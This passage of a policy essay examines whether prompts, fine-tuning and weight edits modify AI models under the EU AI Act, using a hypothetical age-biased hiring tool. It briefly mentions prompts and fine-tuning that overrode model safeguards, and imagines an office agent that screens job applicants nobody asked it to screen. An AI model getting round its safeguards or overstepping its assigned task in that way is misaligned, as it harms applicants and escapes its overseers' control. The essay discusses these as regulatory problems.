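| Replace the past decisions | No more than 500, all from the last three years and for the same types of job | Rank 200 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent age, and reject the new prompt if the older applicants come out more than one place lower on average |
| Reword the instruction | Same selection criteria | Repeat the test on paired CVs and compare a sample of rankings with those of experienced recruiters |
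| Add a criterion, such as how long the applicant is likely to stay | Outside the plan | Carry out a new assessment if the change affects compliance or the tool's purpose |

The test on paired CVs matters more than the limit on examples, because a set of 500 biased decisions would still be within that limit. A real plan would need similar tests for sex, disability and other characteristics. It would also need a rule for updates to the underlying model, since a prompt that worked well with one model may work badly with the next.

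The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, but under the AI Act, providers of hiring systems normally carry out their own conformity assessments. The firm could therefore write a very broad plan and approve it itself. An authority could object later, perhaps after the tool had ranked thousands of people. The Commission's forthcoming guidelines could reduce this problem by requiring plans to set measurable limits.

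A good plan for updating one product can also fail to cover the effects on others. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, a second uses the estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set how readily an alarm is raised on the ward. The first system's vendor updates it under a pre-declared plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But a high score now refers to a different group of patients, so the other two systems may receive scores outside the range on which their vendors tested them. The alarm system could then perform worse even though it has not been changed.

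Language models are especially prone to this because companies often put one model's output straight into another model's prompt. If a vendor changed the system that summarised CVs, the ranking tool's input would change too. The firm could detect this by testing the whole process from application to shortlist, but a plan that covered only the ranking tool's prompt would not require that test.

### When HR staff use a general assistant

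The purpose is less obvious when nobody sets out to build a hiring tool. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. HR staff still screen and rank applicants themselves, but some use the assistant to summarise CVs, and a few ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. In a similar case, university teachers use an assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the students' answers by hand. Schnurr finds it unclear whether either organisation has given the assistant a high-risk purpose. A low threshold for doing so would turn many ordinary users of AI into providers.

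Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts systems from high-risk classification if they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. According to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a law-firm summary, the Commission's draft gives examples such as systems that classify documents or reorganise information without assessing the specific case. The exemption does not apply to profiling, which in EU data protection law means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as someone's performance at work. Osborne Clarke warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

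Putting every CV into the same format would probably pass. Comparing candidates' strengths is much closer to profiling. Summaries fall somewhere in between, because a summary that leaves out an applicant's most relevant job can affect the decision without judging the applicant.

How staff use prompts could help draw the line. A recruiter who asks for a comparison once has hardly changed the purpose of a company-wide assistant. If the department saves that request as a template and tells everyone to use it for each vacancy, it has in effect built a hiring tool. But a rule based only on saved templates would be easy to avoid, because an employer could delete the template and let 30 recruiters type much the same request from memory. A better test would be whether the employer knows about the practice and relies on the results. Knowledge and reliance are harder to prove, particularly because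 the Act defines intended purpose through the provider's documents, and an informal habit may leave no documents.

### When an agent takes on a regulated task

AI agents make the purpose even harder to identify. Suppose a warehouse manager, thinking of overtime, tells an office agent to make sure the night shift has enough staff by Friday. The agent finds 80 old job applications in a shared folder and invites the six applicants who look best to interviews. It has screened job applicants, a high-risk use, although neither the manager nor the vendor told it to.

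Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to such cases because it assumes that somebody decided to change the system's purpose. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the vendor might already be the provider of a high-risk system if it sold the agent as able to handle any office task. If the vendor clearly excluded hiring, the employer would be the more natural candidate for provider, since it gave the agent its goal and access to the folder.

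The argument against the employer is strongest if the employer deliberately gave the agent access to recruitment files. It is weaker if the agent could read every file in the company from its first day, because then no particular decision introduced a hiring purpose. Under the purpose view, the employer could still be responsible from the moment it learned what the agent was doing and let it continue, but that would not help the 74 people the agent had already passed over.

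The European Commission has begun asking for advice on AI agents. On 16 November 2026, the forum that advises it on the AI Act discussed AI agents and AI companions as possible subjects for the forum's work, according to the Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

### When there is no assessed purpose

The test for substantial modification involves comparing a system with what was originally assessed. Schnurr notes that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial conformity assessment for a defined purpose, so the test cannot apply to them in the same way.

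For an ordinary product, supporters of the purpose view can reasonably answer that the first company to give the system a high-risk purpose carries out the first assessment, and later changes can be compared with the version it assessed. The hiring firm would assess version A before using it, and version A would then be the baseline.

The purpose view is a way of regulating products, and it does not work for dangers that exist whatever anyone intends. A general-purpose model might be able to help someone develop a biological weapon even though no company has sold it for that purpose. If a user wrote a prompt that got past the model's safeguards, there would be no product, no provider's document and no intended purpose to compare the use with. The most capable models therefore need other rules as well, which is why the Act has separate rules for models with systemic risk. Those rules depend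 mainly on what a model can do.

This view also depends on having the right list of purposes, and the Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out companion chatbots. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the Commission reviews the list annually and can add uses without a new law. It can only add uses within the eight areas already on the list, such as employment and education. Companionship does not fit naturally into any of them, so adding it would probably require new legislation.

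### When small changes add up

Small changes can also add up to a tool very different from the version the company assessed. Suppose the hiring tool originally shortlisted 30% of applicants over 50. The company requires a full review of any new prompt that lowers this figure by more than two percentage points. Each month it replaces some of the past decisions in the prompt, and each time the figure falls by one point.

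| | Share of over-50s shortlisted | Fall since the previous month | Fall since the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the assessment | 30% | – | – |
| After 1 month | 29% | 1 point | 1 point |
| After 3 months | 27% | 1 point | 3 points |
| After 12 months | 18% | 1 point | 12 points |

The firm has to carry out a review in the third month if it compares each prompt with the version it assessed, but never has to if it compares each prompt only with the previous one. Comparing with the assessed version takes little more work, provided the firm keeps the original prompt and can still run the original model. That may be difficult when the model belongs to a vendor that withdraws old versions.

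A single performance figure may not reveal every kind of drift. Ferrario describes an imaginary hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, its provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. The system's accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that it is still the same product, but its explanations have become useless to doctors, many of whom want a full reassessment. On Ferrario's account, the system counts as the same one only if the provider had planned for such changes and the system still met its requirements to the same degree.

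Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodic reviews of whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that these would create more work for companies. To limit that work, a firm that changed its prompt every day could reasonably test each change automatically and carry out a fuller review once a year, or sooner if any group's shortlisting rate moved too far from its rate under the assessed version.

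## The view that the original provider should control access

The hiring firm's plan to test its own prompts works only if the firm carries it out, and thousands of other firms would have to do the same. People who hold the fourth view would put the main duties on the model's developer. The developer would decide what customers may change, through prompts as well as fine-tuning, and would have to check the results.

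### The advantages of a single gatekeeper

Most businesses use the strongest models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to a model on another company's servers. That company, the host, receives every prompt and training file, so it can inspect, refuse or record them. The host receives the 500 past decisions with every request in version A of the hiring tool, but only once, for training, in version B.

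One host can serve many customers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 late that year. A regulator could inspect Microsoft and OpenAI but could hardly inspect all 18,000 customers. A better filter at the host also protects every customer's users at once, including those of small firms with no machine-learning staff.

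The view also avoids the argument over definitions. If the host has to control both prompts and fine-tuning, nobody needs to decide whether 500 examples in a prompt modify a model.

Under the approach in CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), which introduces Schnurr's paper, the companies best placed to manage risk should be responsible for it. The host is often best placed to manage dangers that recur across customers, such as help with cyberattacks. This is less clear for bias in hiring, because the host may not know what the rankings are for. The AI Act separates duties for the system from duties for the model, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to agents. Control by the host could therefore supplement the firm's duties but could not sensibly replace them.

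A model's host and developer can be different companies. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude models, so a law based on this view would have to specify which company must do the checking.

### How companies control fine-tuning

Fine-tuning has become harder to buy. The summary below draws on OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* as it stood in July 2026, and Anthropic's developer documentation.

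| | Models that customers can fine-tune on examples | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions | Closed to new users |
| Google | Gemini models, with 3.5 Flash as the example in the instructions | Varies by model |
| Amazon | Its own Nova and Titan models, Meta's Llama 3.1 to 3.3, and Claude 3 Haiku | Each model in only one or two US regions |
| Anthropic | None through the Claude API | Customers may ask their contact at the company |

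OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to a notice that a customer quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's forum, active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI withdraws the base models.

Claude has never been widely open to fine-tuning. When AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced the service, Bedrock was the only managed platform that offered it. In July 2026, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model Amazon listed for fine-tuning, although Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that Anthropic had retired it from its own platforms on 20 April. Amazon sets its own retirement dates. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle* policy, for models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, customers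 cannot start new fine-tuning jobs once Amazon has scheduled the model for retirement.

Google's service is more open, but not for every model. In *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer with a live interview product asked for special permission to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The customer had got as far as possible with prompts and wanted the model to better match the product's style and decisions. Google Cloud also recommends starting with prompts and moving to fine-tuning if errors recur. It advertises fine-tuning as a way to save money by removing examples from prompts, so it treats the two methods partly as substitutes.

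A firm that came to OpenAI as a new customer in December 2026 could therefore build version A of the hiring tool but not version B. An existing customer could still build version B, in these steps:

1. The firm uploads a file of training examples. OpenAI requires at least ten and suggests starting with 50, so 500 is plenty.
2. OpenAI screens the file. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another forum post, a customer quoted a message that rejected a file for containing too many examples that violated OpenAI's usage policies, or for trying to produce answers that did.
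3. OpenAI trains the model and keeps the weights. The firm receives a name that it can use to send requests to its tuned model.
4. OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 safety categories, including hate, violence, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the firm which category it was.

In March 2025, Microsoft similarly screened training data for harmful content and tested the tuned model before a customer could deploy it. Google's instructions include an optional evaluation that the customer sets up, and give fluency as the example of what to measure. Google also keeps control of the tuned model by storing and running it in its own cloud.

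None of OpenAI's 13 categories would probably catch a bias against older applicants. The hate category lists race, gender, disability and several other characteristics, but not age, and a shortlist that ranks older applicants last contains nothing hateful to detect. OpenAI tells customers to run their own tests for their particular use. That is sensible advice, but it leaves the hiring firm to run the most important test for a hiring tool.

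### How companies control prompts

Hosts control prompts mainly while customers are using the model. Customers first agree to usage policies that prohibit some purposes and set conditions on others. Software can then check the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* describes a free moderation tool that customers can add to their products, and lists OpenAI's own safeguards, which include safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and monitoring for misaligned behaviour. One of OpenAI's programming interfaces stores the model's responses for 30 days by default, so the company can review them if a problem emerges. A host can also suspend an account.

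These controls also apply to fine-tuned models, which OpenAI tests before the customer can use them. A firm can write a new system prompt and use it with job applicants a minute later, without this extra check.

One customer ran into this difference with a therapy assistant. *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal* reports that OpenAI refused the customer's instructions and examples as training data, but that ChatGPT responded "wonderfully" when the customer gave it the same material. This is weak evidence that the refusal was wrong, since the customer pasted in the examples one at a time and OpenAI may have objected to what they would teach together. It does show that a host can refuse material for training and accept it in prompts.

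### Whether fine-tuning still needs stricter checks

Testing a tuned model in 13 categories and a prompted one in none seems odd if long prompts can have similar effects. The usual reply is that a prompt remains visible and reversible each time someone uses it. In version A, the firm sends the 500 decisions with every new application, so a filter can examine the examples, the request and the answer together. If the host later learns that such examples cause harm, it can refuse the next request that contains them. In version B, later requests do not contain the decisions, so the host's best chance to catch a problem is before the firm starts using the adapter.

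The point about visibility is good, but reversibility does not distinguish the two methods. A host that holds an adapter can disable it as quickly as it can refuse a prompt. Neither step reverses a job applicant's earlier rejection.

Seeing a prompt also helps only if someone checks it for the right problem. No human reviewer would read version A's enormous prompt for each ranking, and a filter designed to find hate speech or weapons advice would not flag its 500 ordinary job applications. As with version B, the host would have to compare the tool's rankings of matched CVs to discover that the examples disadvantage older people.

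Safety research partly supports stricter checks on fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident and sometimes despite the host's defences. They also cite work in which prompts overrode the safeguards of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so prompting is not safe by default either.

Testing before use therefore makes sense for fine-tuning, mainly because the causes of a fine-tuned model's behaviour are harder to see afterwards. The same reasoning supports testing some prompts. A host that caches a long system prompt can already recognise when a customer keeps sending the same text. It could run its safety tests once on the model with that prompt in place, and again whenever the customer changed it. Testing every two-line instruction this way would be expensive and rarely find a problem.

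### Three options for regulating downstream developers

In March 2025, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published the fullest comparison of duties on customers with duties on the original developer. Their paper covers anyone who fine-tunes "or otherwise modifies" another company's model, and its examples of modification include prompting. This definition is broader than the Joint Research Centre study's, partly because Williams and colleagues are concerned with risk, not with whether a new model exists.

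They justify the breadth with a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues on cheap ways to improve a finished model, including prompting, tools and fine-tuning. Most of these improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A modification far below the Commission's one-third threshold can therefore improve a model greatly.

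One option is to regulate downstream developers directly by requiring them to register, document their changes, test the modified model or report incidents. An authority could then act against a company that made a model more dangerous, even if the original developer did nothing. But such rules could burden thousands of small companies, many of which lack the access or information to find the risks they create.

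Another option is to make the original developer deal with what its customers might do. The paper's examples are mostly about fine-tuning, but most of these duties could also apply to prompts.

| Duty on the original developer | Example | Could it cover version A's prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Find out which modifications could increase risk | Yes, with a sample of long prompts |
| Monitoring | Detect fine-tuning on data about chemical or biological weapons, and withdraw access | Yes, by scanning prompts for the same material |
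| Limits on modification | Prevent fine-tuning above 10% of the original training compute, or check it further | No, because a prompt involves no training |
| Vetting | Refuse customers who have broken the rules before | Yes, but the host would have to vet everyone who writes prompts |
| Safety margins | Allow for likely modifications when judging whether a model is safe | Yes |
| Licence terms | Specify prohibited modifications and enforce the prohibition | Yes |

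This option keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on what several developers already do. However, the authority could not act directly against a customer who bypassed the controls. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer might also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the rules forbid the developer itself to do.

The remaining option is to publish voluntary guidance or clarify how negligence law applies, without passing new rules. Courts can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw, but only after somebody has suffered them, and a claimant may struggle to prove which company's change was responsible.

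Williams and colleagues recommend that governments publish guidance at once and that any rules for original developers cover modification by customers. They recommend regulating downstream developers only if serious risks remain. Even then, a company would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the company had either knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way or had other reason to believe that its change could create an unacceptable risk. The company would have to register and show either that its change was safe enough or that it had dealt with the danger.

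The hiring firm would probably fall outside those rules in all three versions, since ranking applicants does not involve removing safeguards and the paper focuses mainly on severe misuse. A company that wrote a system prompt to switch off a regulated model's safeguards could fall under the rules even if it did not train the model. This is a persuasive plan for dangerous capabilities, but a rejected applicant would still have to rely on the rules for high-risk systems.

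### What the EU's code of practice makes developers test

The EU has adopted part of this approach for the most capable models. Its voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, describes how model providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused.

The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. When testing such a model, its developers must try to bring out everything it can do, using techniques such as prompt engineering, fine-tuning, more computation per answer, and software that lets the model use tools. The testers must be at least as skilled at this as the people who might realistically misuse the model. They must also reproduce the conditions in which they expect customers to use it, including the tools customers are likely to connect.

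Safeguards must withstand attacks by prompting or fine-tuning. A developer must also update its risk report if the model's abilities change materially, for instance because it gains access to new tools.

The code therefore considers prompts alongside fine-tuning when identifying dangers. A customer who writes a prompt does not become a model provider under the code, but the original developer must consider such prompts before customers use the model, which is close to what supporters of the fourth view want. However, the code concentrates on four kinds of large-scale risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI could therefore meet all the code's requirements without learning how its models treat job applicants over 50.

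### When the original provider rules out high-risk uses

When a customer turns a general office assistant into a hiring tool and becomes its provider, Article 25(2) of the AI Act still requires the assistant's vendor to cooperate closely and supply the necessary information and reasonable technical access, particularly for the conformity assessment.

The last sentence of Article 25(2) exempts vendors that have clearly ruled out converting their system into a high-risk one. Read literally, it makes the whole paragraph inapplicable, including the part that ends the vendor's role as provider. A vendor that prohibited hiring uses would then remain responsible for a customer's hiring tool, which can hardly be what the legislators wanted. Because the sentence goes on to mention only the duty to hand over documentation, the better reading is that it only excuses the vendor from helping the customer.

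The exemption covers only AI systems, so a provider of a general-purpose model must still give technical information to companies that build on the model, regardless of the provider's terms on hiring.

A general usage policy may not be clear enough to qualify for the exemption. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. A firm could comply by having recruiters approve each shortlist, but its tool would still be high-risk. To qualify, a vendor would have to prohibit the high-risk use altogether.

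People who want the original provider to control access would see this arrangement as backwards. One sentence in a vendor's terms can excuse it from helping a customer, even if the vendor can see in its logs that the customer sends 200 CVs a day. The EU could instead withdraw the exemption from a vendor that knew about the hiring use and kept serving the customer. The customer would then get either help or a clear refusal. Because this change would give vendors a reason not to look, the rule would also have to cover uses that their ordinary monitoring should have revealed.

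### Open weights and private power

A host can control only the models it hosts. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama, anyone can download the model, fine-tune it on their own computer and give it any prompt, and the developer cannot take those copies back. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, listed more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others.

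A cloud company can control access to some of these models. Amazon lets customers upload an open model they have customised and run it on Bedrock, as AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* explains. Amazon tells them to comply with the model's licence. It could also filter the prompts to such a model, even though it had no part in developing it. The hiring firm could avoid this filtering too by running the model in its own office.

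Even where gating works, it gives private companies powers that normally belong to a regulator. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. That may well be a fair reason, but Musk's companies also compete with OpenAI, and the programmers who relied on its models through Cursor had no say in the decision.

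Monitoring also intrudes on people's privacy. Version A's prompt contains 500 people's job applications, and a host with a duty to look for biased hiring would have to examine them, even though the applicants may never have heard of the host. Williams and colleagues warn that such duties could encourage widespread surveillance, especially if hosts had to keep chat logs for long periods. They also worry that developers would prohibit modification altogether to protect themselves. OpenAI's closure of fine-tuning shows how easily a host can do that, though the customer who quoted the notice guessed that the company wanted to save money.

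The customer with the therapy assistant could find no way to appeal. EU law already requires online platforms to give users reasons for suspending their accounts and to offer a way to complain. A law that made hosts police their customers' prompts and training data would need similar protections.

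## How a prompt can act like a change to the weights

In version A of the hiring tool, 500 past decisions in the prompt change the rankings while the weights stay fixed. Some researchers describe this kind of in-context learning as a temporary change to the weights. If they are right, this would weaken the weights view, which relies on a firm distinction between a calculation and its inputs. The mathematics behind the claim is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion.

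### The comparison with gradient descent

In gradient descent, the standard training method, software adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the model's error on some examples.

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) hypothesized that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, does something equivalent to training by gradient descent when it reads examples in a prompt. The paper describes weights that make one simplified layer give the same prediction as a step of gradient descent would. Small transformers trained on suitable problems learned matching weights. But the equivalent training would change a very simple model of the examples, such as a line through some points, not the transformer itself.

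In 2023 Dai and colleagues made the bolder claim that examples in a prompt act like fine-tuning of the language model that reads them. They found that prompting and fine-tuning caused similar changes inside a model. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on models with random weights, which cannot learn from examples in a prompt. On one of the two measures, the untrained models scored about as high as the trained ones (0.18 and 0.17 on one set of texts, where 1 would mean that prompting and fine-tuning pushed the model in exactly the same direction). Deutch and colleagues also noted that when a model reads a prompt, each layer depends only on the layers before it, but in fine-tuning the adjustment to a layer also depends on the layers after it.

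In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that gradient descent in its basic form averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, whereas reordering the examples in a prompt can change a model's answers. They also calculated that the 2022 construction would require more than 99.99% of the numbers in some weight matrices to be zero, which is far from true of real models. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

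### Rewriting a prompt as a weight change

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these objections by proving instead that, for any prompt and question, some change to the weights would give the same output without the prompt. The proof does not require the model to be doing anything like training.

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each made up mainly of an attention layer and a small network. The attention layer gathers information from the earlier text into a list of numbers, or vector, for the current token. The small network then processes this vector, first multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Only the attention layer has access to the earlier text, so a prompt can influence the small network only by changing the vector it receives.

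Let a be the vector when the model reads a question alone, and a + d the vector when examples come first. The examples have shifted the input by d, and the multiplication gives

W(a + d) = Wa + Wd

To get the same result from a alone, the weights must change by some ΔW for which ΔW a = Wd. One solution is

ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries, which equals aᵀa. Multiplying ΔW by a therefore gives Wd × (aᵀa) / ‖a‖² = Wd, as required. The formula works unless every entry of a is zero. Other matrices would also work, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. This matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so it has the same form as the smallest possible LoRA adapter.

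Suppose the vectors have two entries and W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), so multiplying by W leaves the first entry unchanged and doubles the second. The table shows the calculation for two questions asked after the same examples.

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Input without the examples, a | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Shift caused by the examples, d | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Result with the examples, W(a + d) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
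| Wd | (0, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Rows of ΔW | (0, 0) and (2, 0) | (0, 1) and (0, 0) |
| Rows of W + ΔW | (1, 0) and (2, 2) | (1, 1) and (0, 2) |
| Result without the examples, (W + ΔW)a | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

Each edit reproduces the effect of the examples on its own question, but the two edits differ. If the first edit stayed in place for the second question, the result would be (0, 2) instead of (1, 2).

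In this small case, adding the two edits together happens to work for both questions, giving weights with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). The combined edit fails on a third question, a = (1, 1), which the examples do not affect, so d = (0, 0). The output should stay at the original (1, 2), but the edited weights give (2, 4). No other edit could fit all three questions, because the first two already determine all four numbers in the matrix.

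Real transformer blocks have extra steps, which need further corrections. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, worked out these corrections for several current designs and tested them on Google's Gemma 3. In one test, the prompt asked for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. With edited weights and no prompt, the model gave almost exactly the same probabilities for each next token as the original model did with the prompt. However, the software had to calculate new weights for every token, and it first had to run the original model with the full prompt to find out what those weights should reproduce. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to every position in a text, but different positions need different updates.

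Dherin and colleagues call the weight change "implicit" because the stored weights stay the same when a model processes a prompt. The weight change is another way to describe the prompt's effect, and much simpler machines allow similar descriptions. Suppose a calculator multiplies whatever someone types by 3. Typing 3 instead of 2 gives 9, and so would typing 2 into a calculator that multiplies by 4.5, but nobody would conclude that typing a different number modifies the calculator.

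### Making one lasting edit

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for a single edit that would work reasonably well for many questions. Their software runs a model on sample questions with and without an instruction, records the differences, and calculates the edit that best reproduces them overall. They tested the method on the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

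| Task | Accuracy with the prompt | Accuracy with the edit and no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Recalling 32 made-up word pairs | 100% | 91% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

The edit fully replaced the prompt for arithmetic but lost much of its effect for capitals. On the made-up pairs, accuracy also fell sharply when the questions were formatted differently from those used to calculate the edit. A lasting edit is therefore an approximation, and its quality has to be tested for each task.

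### Techniques between prompting and training

Several practical techniques combine features of prompting and training.

A soft prompt consists of trained vectors instead of words. A model normally converts each token of text into a fixed vector. With a soft prompt, software places additional vectors before the user's text and adjusts them by gradient descent, without changing the model's weights. The resulting vectors need not correspond to any words. Prefix-tuning is similar but usually supplies trained vectors to every layer of the model, not just the first. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) describes a method that starts with the vectors for real examples and trains them further. The hiring firm could do this with its 500 decisions, starting with version A's prompt, but no recruiter could read the resulting vectors.

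In context distillation, a company trains a model to behave as if it had been given a prompt. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers questions with the prompt in place. The other copy, the student, receives only the questions, and the company adjusts the student's weights until its output probabilities resemble the teacher's. The company can then use the student without the prompt.

A context cache stores the intermediate numbers a model computes from a prompt. Loading the cache gives the same answers as having the model read the prompt again, apart from small rounding differences. A company can also train the numbers in a cache, for example so that a small cache can replace a large one.

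| Technique | Do the model's weights change? | Does training occur? | What can the company ship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in a prompt | No | No | The text |
| Stored context cache | No | No | A file that works only with the same model |
| Soft prompt or prefix-tuning | No | Yes | A small file of trained vectors |
| Trained context cache | No | Yes | A file that works only with the same model |
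| Context distillation | Yes, or the company adds an adapter | Yes | New weights or an adapter |
| Edit calculated from a formula | Yes | No gradient descent | New weights or the edit itself |

A stored cache and a trained prefix can have the same format, so an auditor might not be able to tell from the file which one a company made. Yet the Joint Research Centre study's approach would treat them differently, because it counts prompt tuning, but not prompting, as a modification.

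Recent work makes it harder to distinguish prompting a model from changing its weights. *PatchKV* (2026) starts with a compressed context cache, calculates a change to the weights that makes up for the lost information, and merges it into the model. A company that only wanted to save memory would end up with new weights. *Latent Harness* (2026) instead packages an agent's behaviour as a set of shifts to the model's intermediate values, which a company can export, load elsewhere and vary in strength without changing the weights. The formulas in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) change weights directly, without gradient descent.

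### Writing the effect of examples into the weights

In weight-space programming, one AI model reads another model's weights and edits them without gradient descent. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested how well these edits can replace examples in a prompt.

The editors were four leading models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Each worked mainly on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 494 million parameters. Each editor received 16 examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite or a verb's past tense. It had to change the small model's weights so that the model could do the task with no examples in its prompt, and it could run the model at most 50 times.

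Without examples, the unedited model answered only 0.3% of the test questions correctly; it usually just copied the input. With 16 examples in the prompt, it answered 89.3% correctly. The editors' finished edits averaged 88.5% to 93.0% without any examples, about as good as fine-tuning. Claude Opus 5.5's average was 90.4% for finished edits, but 80.5% when unfinished runs were included.

Skianis and Likas also measured how closely the edited model resembled the original model with examples in its prompt.

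| Measure | What it compares | Averages for the four editors | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | The share of test questions on which both give the same answer | 83% to 87% | At most 6% before editing |
| KL divergence | Their probabilities for the first token of the answer, where 0 means identical | 0.23 to 0.91 | 4.3 to 5.5 before editing |
| Cosine similarity | The directions in which the edit and the examples shift the model's internal numbers, where 1 means the same direction | 0.51 to 0.71 | 0.04 to 0.15 for random edits |

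These figures show a strong resemblance, but much of the agreement comes from questions that both models answered correctly. When the prompted model was wrong, the edited model repeated its mistake only 12% to 20% of the time. This matters for hiring, where there is often no correct ranking and an investigator would want to know whether two tools share errors and prejudices.

The editors usually measured the shift that the examples caused inside the small model. This shift is closely related to d in the formula above. They then changed the weights so the model would add the shift by itself. Many edits included a detector that switched the shift on only when a prompt had the format used in the test. Claude Fable 5.1's edits were especially small, changing a median of 8,512 numbers, about 0.002% of the model.

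Because of the detector, the edits often failed when the prompt's format changed. When Skianis and Likas changed the labels "Input" and "Output" to "Q" and "A", accuracy fell to 13% with Claude Fable 5.1's edits but was still 89% with examples in the prompt. GPT-6 Astra's edits did much better when it knew that the test would use four formats, averaging 78% across them. On five other formats they reached only 21%, compared with 80% for examples in the prompt.

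The editors also used their own knowledge. In about half of the runs that Skianis and Likas checked, the editor had added examples it wrote itself. When the rules limited the editors to the 16 examples, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 85.8% and GPT-6 Astra 81.0%. An editor that built a hiring tool this way might add its own assumptions about good applicants to the firm's 500 decisions.

A single edit based directly on Dherin and colleagues' formula scored only 13%, although Skianis and Likas think a better version might score higher. The low score is consistent with the result that each question needs its own edit.

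Another experiment tested an instruction instead of a set of answers. Adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised a larger Qwen model's accuracy from 40.8% to 59.0%. Two editors were given 16 worked solutions that didn't include the phrase, and their edits raised accuracy to 59.1% without adding the phrase to the problems. In the closest case, the edit and the phrase shifted the model's internal numbers in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95.

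### What follows for a rule based on weights

These experiments show that a rule based on weights can treat nearly identical behaviour differently. Suppose the hiring firm replaced version A's prompt with an edit to 8,512 of the model's weights and got similar shortlists. Supporters of the weights view would have to say that the firm had modified the model, although applicants might notice no difference. These supporters could not dismiss the edit as too small to count, because their view excludes prompts of any length.

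There can still be good reasons for such a rule. An edit travels with the weights to other companies, and it can affect unrelated uses of the same model. Gemini 4 Argon's edits, for instance, reduced the small model's accuracy on other tasks by an average of 13 percentage points. A prompt has no such effect once the firm removes it. But these reasons concern control and side effects, and they do not show that a change to the weights produces a special kind of behaviour.

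Dherin and colleagues' theorem does not establish the opposite rule either. It applies equally to a greeting and to 500 hiring decisions, so if it proved that version A modifies the model, it would also prove that every user does. Any legal distinction between a company's standing prompt and a user's question would need a different basis.

### What prompts may be unable to do

The theorem expresses the effect of a prompt as a weight change, but a prompt can't reproduce every weight change that training can make. Training can change W in any direction, while a prompt can only produce shifts that the existing attention layers can generate from text.

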